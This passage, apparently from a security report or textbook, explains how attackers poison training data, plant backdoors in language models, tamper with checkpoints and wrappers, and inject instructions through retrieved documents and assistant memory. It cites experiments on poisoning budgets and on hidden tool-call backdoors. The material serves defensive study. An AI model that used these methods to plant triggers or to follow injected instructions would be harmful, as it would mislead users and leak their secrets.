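Costa and colleagues' attack degrades the model's performance in general. The earliest known poisoning attacks had the same aim, according to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. In 2008, researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, so that the filter began to block real messages. Operators can usually detect such an attack because the model's ordinary performance figures drop. At the bank, it would sabotage the model but would not get any particular payment released.

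A targeted attack changes the output for a few cases the attacker has chosen, such as payments to one account. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting a few examples of the case with the wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on attackers who cannot choose labels and must alter the examples themselves. Other attacks target a whole group of similar cases and need poisoned records in proportion to the group's size. Overall accuracy may hardly change if the group is small.

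A trigger is the input feature that activates a backdoor. Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors in 2017 with BadNets, an attack on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. In the example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, the model classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign but still recognised ordinary stop signs.

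Since BadNets, researchers have built backdoors into speech recognition, malware detection and language models. Some of these backdoors need no visible change to the data. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 result that relabelling alone can plant a trigger, so the bank's supplier might not need to alter the payment records themselves.

A backdoor gives the attacker the most precise control, because they decide at the time of use which case to affect. At the bank, an accomplice could put the trigger in the reference field of one payment and leave it out of the next. In the bank's tests, the model would perform normally on every payment without the trigger.

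The equation for logistic regression also suggests why a backdoor may need few poisoned records. A record directly affects a feature's weight only if it has that feature. Clean records do not contain the trigger, so they have no direct effect on its weight, and adding a million more would not undo the poison's effect. By contrast, the supplier who wanted a $7,000 payment released was working against every clean record in the data. Language models are much more complicated because the same weights handle many different inputs and further clean text can overwrite what the poison changed. Experiments are needed to determine whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters in these models.

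### The experiment with 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pre-training data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow, which makes the attack less practical. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025).

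Researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

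Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of its output. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

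The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The threshold for this attack therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The models also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the largest had by then trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

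The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 × 13 billion = 260 billion tokens, and

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The attack worked equally well when their share was more than 20 times smaller.

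Document length matters for Graf and colleagues' estimate of how many web comments an attacker would have to post. Their test comments averaged about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would carry about 12,500 tokens of poison rather than 420,000. Souly and colleagues did not test poison that short, so an attacker limited to comments might need many more than 250.

#### Does the count or the share matter?

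Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The examples were less effective when many of them were packed into the same batch, the group of examples processed before each update of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

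They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. However, it predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, fewer than observed, so it is a better guide to the general trend than to exact numbers.

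The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour and the training settings. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised that number for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, and *SilentCall* (2026) describes one that causes an agent to make hidden calls to its tools.

| Work | Training | Backdoor behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
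|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | Responds to input length | 90 for 91% success on average |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | Hidden tool calls | About 1,000 for 90% success, never fewer than 750 |

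The last row comes from 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was roughly ten times as high as for the German backdoor. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold for controlling a language model.

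Clean data can help an attacker plant a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some models failed to learn a backdoor from a small set of poisoned examples alone, but learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. If every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data shows that the trigger is the feature that matters, and clean examples without it provide that evidence. In the *SilentCall* experiments, benign data likewise kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. With too much poison, the model misbehaved all the time and was easy to catch. A developer therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by diluting poisoned data with clean data or by inspecting examples one by one.

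#### Limits of the result

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an attacker can use it for little besides disruption. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful can only be measured after fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model in the experiment was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

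Further training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia models this way, the German backdoor slowly became less successful, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In a related test, the same clean training made the backdoor more precise because the model stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

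Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 examples cut it to below 30%. Developers doing real safety training do not know which behaviour to correct, so this test may overstate how well the defence works. Souly and colleagues did not put any of the 72 models through realistic post-training, and they say that earlier findings on whether backdoors survive it are inconclusive. Since then, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has reported a backdoor that survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, about 600 times the 0.00016%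 share.

### Poisoning more than one round of training

A developer may buy fine-tuning examples from one contractor and comparisons between answers from another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues examined what happens when attackers reach one or both of these datasets. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

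Researchers fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing a trigger phrase with an answer that complied. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. They almost always refused harmful requests without it.

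Sanderson and colleagues then put the models through preference training, comparing two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the model to earn high scores from a separate reward model, which is itself trained on those pairs. For both methods, the researchers poisoned the data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared.

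Clean preference training of either kind reduced the success of the fine-tuning backdoor to almost zero in every model. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the backdoor was gone. The results for DPO on the smallest model show what happened when the attacker also poisoned the preference data.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success after DPO |
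|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a poisoning budget of 1.5% across fine-tuning and DPO works better than using it all on DPO. The comparison is loose, because 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs are shares of different datasets and can't be added together. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is also small. The table is better evidence that access to the later stage is more useful to an attacker, who could succeed by poisoning only the preference data but not by poisoning only the fine-tuning data.

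With PPO, the attack worked only when both stages were poisoned. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, nor did poisoning the fine-tuning data alone, but together they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. This is the best support for Sanderson and colleagues' claim that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, because the fine-tuning could not have made the later poison effective if it had left no trace. It is unclear why they name the 1.7-billion-parameter model in their chart of this comparison, since they elsewhere describe that model as entirely resistant to the combined attack.

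Sanderson and colleagues found that a clean round of DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the later poison could not revive it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO. When two attackers used different triggers and knew nothing of each other, the one who poisoned the later stage had the larger effect.

A developer who tests each dataset's influence separately can therefore miss an attack. A contractor's fine-tuning examples may seem harmless after clean preference training, but may become harmful if the developer later buys preference data from a supplier compromised by the same attacker. Some newer training methods avoid part of this risk. For example, group relative policy optimisation can score answers by fixed rules, such as whether a program runs correctly, which leaves no outside preference labels to poison.

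### Editing or replacing the checkpoint

Someone who can write to the model store can change the model directly, without solving the two-level problem. The eight-payment model consists of one number, the boundary, which the label supplier had to find the right pair of labels to move from 6 to 7.5. An attacker with write access could simply enter 7.5, or any other value, and would know in advance which payments the bank would release.

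Vassilev and colleagues call such direct changes model poisoning. Smith and Ingram argue that such attacks are often more practical than the mathematical ones in academic papers, provided the attacker already has access to the system. Much of their argument depends on this access, and few people can write to a company's model store.

Large models are harder to edit by hand, because nobody can tell which of several billion weights controls a given behaviour. Some methods can edit selected weights, but not always reliably. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compared one of them, BadEdit, with backdoors planted through data. BadEdit's backdoors survived further fine-tuning better in larger models, but they worked only 48% to 54% of the time. One of the data-based backdoors kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in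 one with 1.5 billion.

An attacker with write access has a simpler option. They can copy the model, fine-tune the copy on as much poisoned data as they like, and replace the original after checking that the backdoor works and the copy performs normally on ordinary cases. The limits on P disappear because the attacker controls the whole training set.

| | Poisoning the data | Editing or replacing the checkpoint |
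|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Write access to some of the training data | Write access to the stored model |
| Control over the result | Uncertain, since the developer's training decides the weights | Close to complete for a replaced file |
| Chance to test first | Only on the attacker's own imitation of the model | Yes, on the actual file |
| What a file fingerprint shows | Nothing wrong, since the developer's own software produced the file | A mismatch, if someone recorded the fingerprint of the genuine file |
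| After the next training run from scratch | The effect can return, if the records are still in the data | The effect disappears, if the data and software are clean |

Some kinds of access fall between the two columns. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. A malicious participant can send any change, but the server mixes it with everyone else's. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoors planted this way fade if the attacker stops taking part. They also describe an attack on the training software that alters only its random choices, yet reduces accuracy on classes the attacker picks. In that attack, the dataset would be clean and the developer would run the training.

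A checkpoint can also change after training without an attacker touching it. Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision so it can run on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2021 to 2024 in which an attacker prepared a model so that this rounding triggered malicious behaviour, and their 2025 survey still lists the conversion as a point of attack. Testing the full-precision file would not reveal the behaviour, because it appears only after compression.

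### From stored data to a running model

Poisoned records have no effect until somebody runs the training procedure A on them. The new checkpoint must then reach production, the system that handles real cases, through a step called promotion. A tampered checkpoint needs no training run, but it has no effect until production software loads it. An attacker who overwrites the file that the software loads at startup may only have to wait for a restart. If production is set to load an exact version of the model, the attacker must also change that setting or persuade someone to approve the new version.

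Many organisations have automated retraining and deployment, because a model that never learns from new cases becomes less accurate as the world changes. Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model on the first of each month, and the supplier delivers false labels on 20 March. On 1 April the training job uses them to compute new weights. A test program then compares the new model with the old one, and the deployment software puts the new model into use if accuracy has not dropped. The accomplice sends the payment on 2 April. Nobody at the bank made a decision about these particular labels, because the automated process accepts whatever data comes from a supplier the bank already trusts.

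The accuracy test may miss poisoning. In the example with eight payments, the poisoned boundary of 7.5 still puts all eight on the correct side, so the model would score 100% against the true labels. It fails only on amounts between 6 and 7.5, and the test contains none. Backdoors similarly pass when the test lacks the inputs that trigger them. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on standard tests of language and reasoning and found no significant difference. Such tests are likely to catch only poisoning that degrades the model's general performance.

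Attackers have relied on frequent updates before. Vassilev and colleagues list three early cases:

- In 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, where it learned from conversations as they happened. Users had poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, so that it would let their later messages through.
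- Others uploaded many similar samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused the system to misclassify that family.

The attackers did not need access to the training software in these cases, because the operators were already feeding new material into it. Software that detects attacks on factories and power plants likewise often retrains on recent sensor readings, since machinery changes with age. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor while those readings are being collected can teach the detector to accept the signals that a later attack will produce.

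Poisoning can take much longer to affect a large language model. The developer fixes the pre-training data before a run that may last months, and may not release the finished model until long after that. An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot tell which run will include them, whether the developer will filter them out, or how later training will change the behaviour they are meant to produce. Fine-tuning and preference training happen more often and use much less data, so an attacker with access to those datasets can expect a quicker and more predictable result.

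How long the damage lasts also depends on how the developer retrains. If the bank trains from scratch each month on the past year's payments, the supplier's false labels affect every model for a year and then drop out. If it continues from the previous month's checkpoint, deleting the labels does not undo their effect, because the next model starts from weights they helped produce.

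## How a deployed model's outputs can be changed without retraining

Anyone who can edit a document that a model reads, or the code around the model, can change its outputs without modifying its weights. The change may take effect on the next request.

Suppose the bank also gives its fraud analysts an assistant built on a large language model. An analyst asks whether to release a held payment to a company called Marlow Trading. The request goes through five stages:

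1. A gateway applies routing rules, which select the version of the model that will answer.
2. The wrapper, the program code around the model, looks up documents about the payee. It also fetches the assistant's memory, the notes it saved from earlier conversations.
3. The wrapper puts the question, documents and notes into a prompt template, a fixed text that contains the bank's instructions to the model.
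4. The inference server, the software that runs the model, processes the prompt. It may use a copy of the weights that engineers have converted to lower numerical precision.
5. The wrapper edits the model's text, for example by removing forbidden content or adding a list of sources, and shows the result to the analyst.

The earlier equation y = f(θ, x, c) expands to

y = w(f(q(θᵣ), t(x, c, h)))

where x is the analyst's question. The other symbols each mark a place where somebody could interfere.

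| Symbol | Component | Who may be able to change it |
|---|---|---|
| r | Routing rules, which select the weights θᵣ | Staff who manage deployments |
| c | Retrieved documents | Anyone whose text the store collects, perhaps including Marlow Trading |
| h | Memory | The user, and sometimes the author of a link the user clicks |
| t | Prompt template | The assistant's developers, and whoever wrote the code they copied |
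| q | Numerical conversion | Engineers who prepare the model for use |
| w | Final editing by the wrapper | The assistant's developers, and whoever wrote the code they copied |

Outsiders can reach c and h most easily. To change the other components, they usually need access to the bank's software, which they might get through a compromised package, a stolen credential or a malicious repository.

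### Retrieval poisoning

A poisoned document has to pass two tests. The search software must retrieve it for the user's question, and the model must then change its answer because of it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

Most retrieval systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software compares the question's vector u with each document's vector v, often by cosine similarity:

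sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system passes the k highest-scoring documents to the model. Because k is small, a poisoned document that gets in also displaces a genuine one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this loss of evidence as a separate failure because it happens before the model reads the poisoned document.

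*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the standard early experiment. Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. For every question, they added five poisoned texts to the document store, which for the Natural Questions dataset already held 2,681,468 genuine texts. Each poisoned text began with the question itself, so that the software would retrieve it, followed by a passage of about 30 words that supported the wrong answer. The system retrieved five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attacker's answer appeared somewhere in the output for 97% of the questions.

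They also tried each half of the poisoned text separately on Natural Questions:

| Poisoned text | Poisoned share of the retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage only | 48% | 69% |
| The question, then the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Repeating the question got the text retrieved but gave the model no reason to change its answer. The false passage alone was persuasive, but the software often ranked genuine texts above it. On another dataset, HotpotQA, false passages without the question made up 99% of the retrieved texts and succeeded every time.

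The attacker in this experiment had two large advantages. They knew the exact wording of the question, and they could add as many texts as the system retrieved, so nearly all the texts given to the model were poisoned. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the method works only when the system retrieves more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. *Confundo* (2026) adds that earlier attacks relied on documents short enough to escape preprocessing. Real systems split longer documents into chunks and index each one separately, so the part written to match the question can end up in a different chunk from the false claim.

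Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with only one poisoned text per question. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 responses contained the attacker's answer, compared with 96 when they added five texts. But a response can mention a false answer in order to reject it. When a second language model judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, the count for one text fell from 60 to 35, with nine more responses uncertain. On Natural Questions, it fell from 64 to 42. The higher counts also include responses that the poisoning didn't cause, because at least 13 of the 100 HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer when the store was clean.

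One poisoned text therefore succeeds much less often than 97% of the time, although misleading a third of the answers would still be serious at the bank. These measurements come from small models, and newer ones may be better or worse at noticing that a passage contradicts the others.

How well a defence appears to work also depends on the scoring rule. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved texts and tries to resolve conflicts between them. With one poisoned text on HotpotQA, 60 answers still contained the false claim, but the number endorsing it fell from 35 to 11. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence instead raised endorsements to 61. A detector that looks for suspicious retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one poisoned text but none with five, presumably because a poisoned text no longer stands out when its neighbours are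 also poisoned.

#### Getting unrelated instructions retrieved

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker wants the model to follow a hidden instruction rather than repeat a false fact. Such an instruction is harder to get retrieved, because an instruction to send a file somewhere, for example, has little in common with a question about travel expenses. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, placed hidden instructions in 11 standard document collections and found that ordinary questions never retrieved them. Many earlier experiments had avoided this problem by giving the model the malicious text directly.

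Chang and colleagues then put a short prefix before the instruction. An automated search tried many prefixes, computed the resulting vectors with the embedding model, and concentrated on the kinds of prefix that came closest to the target question. The attacker could add only one text and could not see the other documents or the embedding model's inner workings. Retrieval rose to nearly 100% across the 11 collections and eight embedding models, for as little as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's. In one test, a single poisoned email led a group of GPT-4o agents to send out secret login keys in more than 80% of trials.

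Repeating the question worked well in PoisonedRAG but gave only modest gains here, probably because PoisonedRAG's passages were already about the question, while these instructions could be about anything. To make the bank's assistant give false information about Marlow Trading, an attacker can write an ordinary page about it without searching for a special prefix. Either way, the attacker must guess roughly what the analyst will ask.

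#### A false web page outside the laboratory

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that, as a test, he had published a page on his own website ranking himself first among technology journalists at competitive hot-dog eating, based on a championship that does not exist. According to his account, which the Namibian Sun reprinted, the Gemini app and the AI answers above Google's search results repeated the ranking within 24 hours. ChatGPT also repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke.

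The change happened so quickly that it probably came through retrieval, since developers do not retrain large models overnight. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classes the event as an AI incident rather than a hazard, because the systems had already passed the false claims on to users. However, Germain's subject made the attack easy, because there were probably no honest rankings of hot-dog-eating journalists to compete with his page. There might be just as few pages about a small company such as Marlow Trading, which could write most of them itself.

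### Memory poisoning

A poisoned document can affect anyone who asks a matching question. A poisoned memory usually affects one user, but the assistant may consult it in every later conversation, long after the page or message it came from is gone.

Microsoft (2026) found that companies already advertise by hiding instructions in requests to AI assistants. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request also contains a hidden instruction, for example to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, as well as free tools for making them.

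The assistant is then a confused deputy, because only the user has the right to decide what it remembers, but the company makes that decision through the user's click. If an analyst at the bank summarised a page on Marlow Trading's website, this could leave a note in the assistant's memory that the company is reliable, and the assistant might repeat that claim weeks later in advice about a different payment.

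Microsoft counted the prompts it found, so its figures show that companies are trying this, but not how often an assistant stored the instruction or later followed it. The success rate probably varies between assistants and over time, as developers change what can be saved to an assistant's memory through a link.

### Wrapper code and configuration

Developers often download a model together with example wrapper code and a metadata file that holds the code's settings. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng examined an attacker who republishes a genuine model with an altered wrapper and metadata file, leaving the weights and training data unchanged. After the model produces an answer, the wrapper either alters it or passes it on as it is.

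The wrapper changed the answer only if a hidden marker in its code matched a value in the metadata file and the wrapper itself was the version the attacker had prepared. "Conjunctive" refers to this combination. Arif and colleagues also built simpler versions, with the trigger in only one of the two files. These worked too, but anyone who read the file could see the trigger, whereas in the combined version neither file looks suspicious on its own.

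The tests covered 15 language and vision-language models in 75 combinations of model and configuration. The main test used five models. The changes to the outputs were deliberately harmless, such as an added banner. The wrapper made the correct decision every time. The reported success rate instead measures how often the change was still visible or usable after other software had formatted the output.

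| Model | No defence | Metadata inspection | Wrapper scan | PromptShield, which filters suspicious text | Signature on the weights but not the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 74% | 72% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 77% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 76% | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 82% |

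Ordinary performance tests would have missed the tampering. On six of seven datasets, the score moved by less than two percentage points. On the seventh, which is scored by comparing image captions word for word, it fell by almost 11 points because the banner had become part of the caption. The check added less than 0.5% to the response time on average.

The number of models makes the evidence look broader than it is, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished. As Arif and colleagues acknowledge, an attack that works on one model should therefore work on any other. It is also unclear why the success rate dropped by 12 to 23 points when they signed only the weights, since that signature doesn't affect what the wrapper does. The combined version needs a secret key when it runs, and an attacker who can supply one to the bank's servers already has some access there and might have simpler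 options.

Checking a model's weights does not detect changes to the code around them. If an attacker replaces that code, w, with w′, the weights θ stay the same, and the hash of the model file still correctly matches the recorded one.

An altered wrapper can have the same effect as a backdoor in the model's weights, without any training. Suppose the bank's fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.9 and the threshold τ is 0.7. The altered wrapper subtracts 0.3 from the score of any payment with a certain reference, so the screening software receives 0.6 and releases the money.

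According to Arif and colleagues, signing the wrapper and metadata as well as the weights blocks the attack, because any later change to those files invalidates the signature. The user must also check who signed the bundle, since an attacker can sign an altered one. Arif and colleagues also propose a run-time check that compares the running wrapper with a trusted copy and records the result. This check requires a clean copy, which many open-source projects do not provide.

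#### Routing and numerical conversion

A settings change can also select different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus point to gateway rules, which decide which clients get which version of a model, and traffic-splitting rules, which send some requests elsewhere. Operators use these rules to test a new version on a few users. Someone with permission to edit them could send the bank's requests to an old version with a known weakness, and every model file would still pass its hash check.

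Customers of an outside model provider have even less control over r. In one early case that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. The provider published no list of changes, and customers could not go back to the earlier version. No attacker was involved, but a customer who could not detect or reverse the provider's own change would also struggle to detect or reverse one made by an intruder at the provider.

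Numerical conversion has smaller effects, which matter mostly for borderline cases. If the fraud model scores a payment at 0.702 and the converted copy scores it at 0.698, the bank releases a payment it would otherwise have held. The software that runs the model can cause similar differences even with the same weights, because it may perform the calculations differently. An attacker would struggle to aim such small shifts at a chosen payment unless they had prepared the weights in advance. But conversion complicates checking, because the converted file has a different fingerprint from the original and the bank must record both.

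### From a model file to shared servers

The attacks described so far change a model's answers. An attacker can also use a model file to gain ordinary access rights on the computers that run it. The Hacker News reported in April 2024 that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, had done this at Hugging Face, which stores and runs models for its users.

Researchers uploaded a private Pickle model with code hidden in it and ran it on Hugging Face's servers. Loading the file also ran the code, which gave the researchers the rights of one container, a partly isolated environment for a single customer's program. The container was part of a cluster of machines that many customers shared. From inside it, the researchers could reach an internal cloud service that gives each machine its identity, and they used that identity to obtain the machine's rights. They could then list the other containers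 in the cluster and read stored secrets.

This is privilege escalation in the conventional sense. Moving from the container to the machine beneath it was a vertical step. The secrets could have allowed a horizontal step into other customers' private models, but Wiz describes this only as a possibility and does not report taking anyone's models. The attack used the model's file to get code onto the server and then exploited a common mistake in the cluster's configuration, and the model's predictions played no part in it.

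Wiz found a second weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications. Code that ran while the platform was building one customer's application could overwrite the stored container images of other customers' applications. An attacker could have used this to change the wrapper code in applications they had no permission to edit.

Hugging Face stated that it had resolved all the issues behind the exploit and had separated and strengthened the environments where models run. It continued to allow Pickle files because many developers still used them, but it scanned them, put warnings on dangerous ones and promoted Safetensors, a format designed as a secure alternative. Scanning alone would not have stopped Wiz, which found that the platform would run a model even after its scanner had marked the file as dangerous. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was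 working with Hugging Face to detect unsafe model files. The intrusion by AI agents in July 2026 showed that the platform remains a target, but it is not evidence that the 2024 repairs failed.

#### Servers that anyone can reach

Many organisations run models on their own servers, using programs such as Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing the AI Agent*, a Tencent report, that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often install this software and leave it open to untrusted networks. If such a server does not require a password, an attacker can use its computing power, copy its models or replace them with poisoned ones. Some related tools for building AI workflows also run code on request, so an attacker who reaches one can control the whole machine.

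An attacker does not need to escalate privileges on a server that gives administrator rights to anyone who connects. Such a server is a simpler target than Hugging Face's cluster, where Wiz had to combine a malicious file with a configuration mistake.

Yang and colleagues explain that many ordinary security scanners do not recognise the software on these servers, and that its irregular version numbers make it hard to tell whether an installation has a known flaw. Llama.cpp, for instance, uses build numbers such as b7824 instead of the usual three-part versions. Tencent's scanner covers more than 75 AI components with over 1,400 vulnerability rules. These figures indicate how many weaknesses are known, but they do not measure how many servers are exposed or how often attackers find them.

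### Comparing the three routes

An attacker can change a model's outputs by poisoning its training data or the content it retrieves, or by changing the code and settings around it. These methods differ in the access they require and in how long their effects last.

| | Training data | Retrieved documents | Wrapper or configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Write access to some training records | The ability to publish where the document store collects its material | Write access to code or settings, or a developer who installs an altered bundle |
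| Time to take effect | The next training run and release: days for some classifiers, many months for a large language model | Once the software has indexed the document and somebody asks a matching question; under a day in Germain's test | The next restart, or the next request |
| Persistence | Until retraining on clean data, and sometimes longer if training continues from the old weights | Until someone removes the document from the index | Until someone restores the file or a new release overwrites it |
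| Reversal | Find the bad records and retrain | Delete the document and every chunk made from it | Restore the previous version |

Memory poisoning works about as fast as retrieval poisoning, but it is harder to clean up across an organisation because each user may have a separate memory. If 40 analysts clicked the same link, the bank would have to correct all 40 memories.

Retrieval poisoning requires the least access and takes effect quickly, but it works only for questions that cause the software to retrieve the poisoned document. A configuration change can affect every request and gives the attacker nearly complete control, but it requires access that few outsiders have. Tampering with training data requires an intermediate level of access and is the slowest and least predictable of the three.

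Restoring a document store or a settings file may take minutes, but finding out what to restore can take much longer. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which staff rebuild the document index, tighten a filter and edit the prompt. Nothing crashes, and the dashboards show normal speed and error rates. Unless the system recorded which version of each component produced each answer, the staff cannot tell which change was responsible, or whether an attacker also changed something.

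Delay can also make a temporary change permanent. If the bank trains its next assistant on the current one's answers, a false document about Marlow Trading in the retrieval store can affect the training data and then the new assistant's weights, and deleting the document would no longer remove its effect.

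## How corrupted outputs become decisions and actions

A false fraud score or a misleading answer does damage only when a person or system acts on it. The decision rule π determines which actions an output can cause. Software may compare a score with a threshold, a person may accept a recommendation, or an agent may execute a tool call, which is model output that names a tool and the inputs to give it. An attacker who controls the output gains at most the authority π gives that output.

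| Link | What the output settles | Most the attacker can gain | What may still stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and threshold | Which of two fixed actions the software takes | The release of a payment that somebody has already submitted | Other fixed rules, such as a limit on amounts |
| Recommendation | The advice a person receives | Whatever that person may do, if they follow the advice | The person's own doubts, or a colleague's approval |
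| Tool call | The action and its details | Everything the agent's credentials allow | Checks outside the model |

### Scores, recommendations and tool calls

An attacker who fully controls the bank's fraud score can hold or release a payment but cannot change its amount or payee. The attacker must first submit a fraudulent payment, perhaps from a customer's stolen account, which then needs a low score to pass screening. But the software applies the rule to every payment, and no analyst looks at the ones it releases.

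When the bank's assistant advises an analyst to release a held payment, the attacker also depends on the analyst:

P(release) = P(assistant advises release) × P(analyst accepts | assistant advises release)

In Dahal and Xiong's tests, one poisoned document led a small model to endorse the false answer to 35% of questions on one dataset. If analysts accepted 80% of such advice (an invented figure), the attacker would succeed 28% of the time. The analyst's authority limits what the attacker can do. If a junior analyst may release up to $50,000, the attacker cannot release more through them. The bank's records would also list the analyst as responsible.

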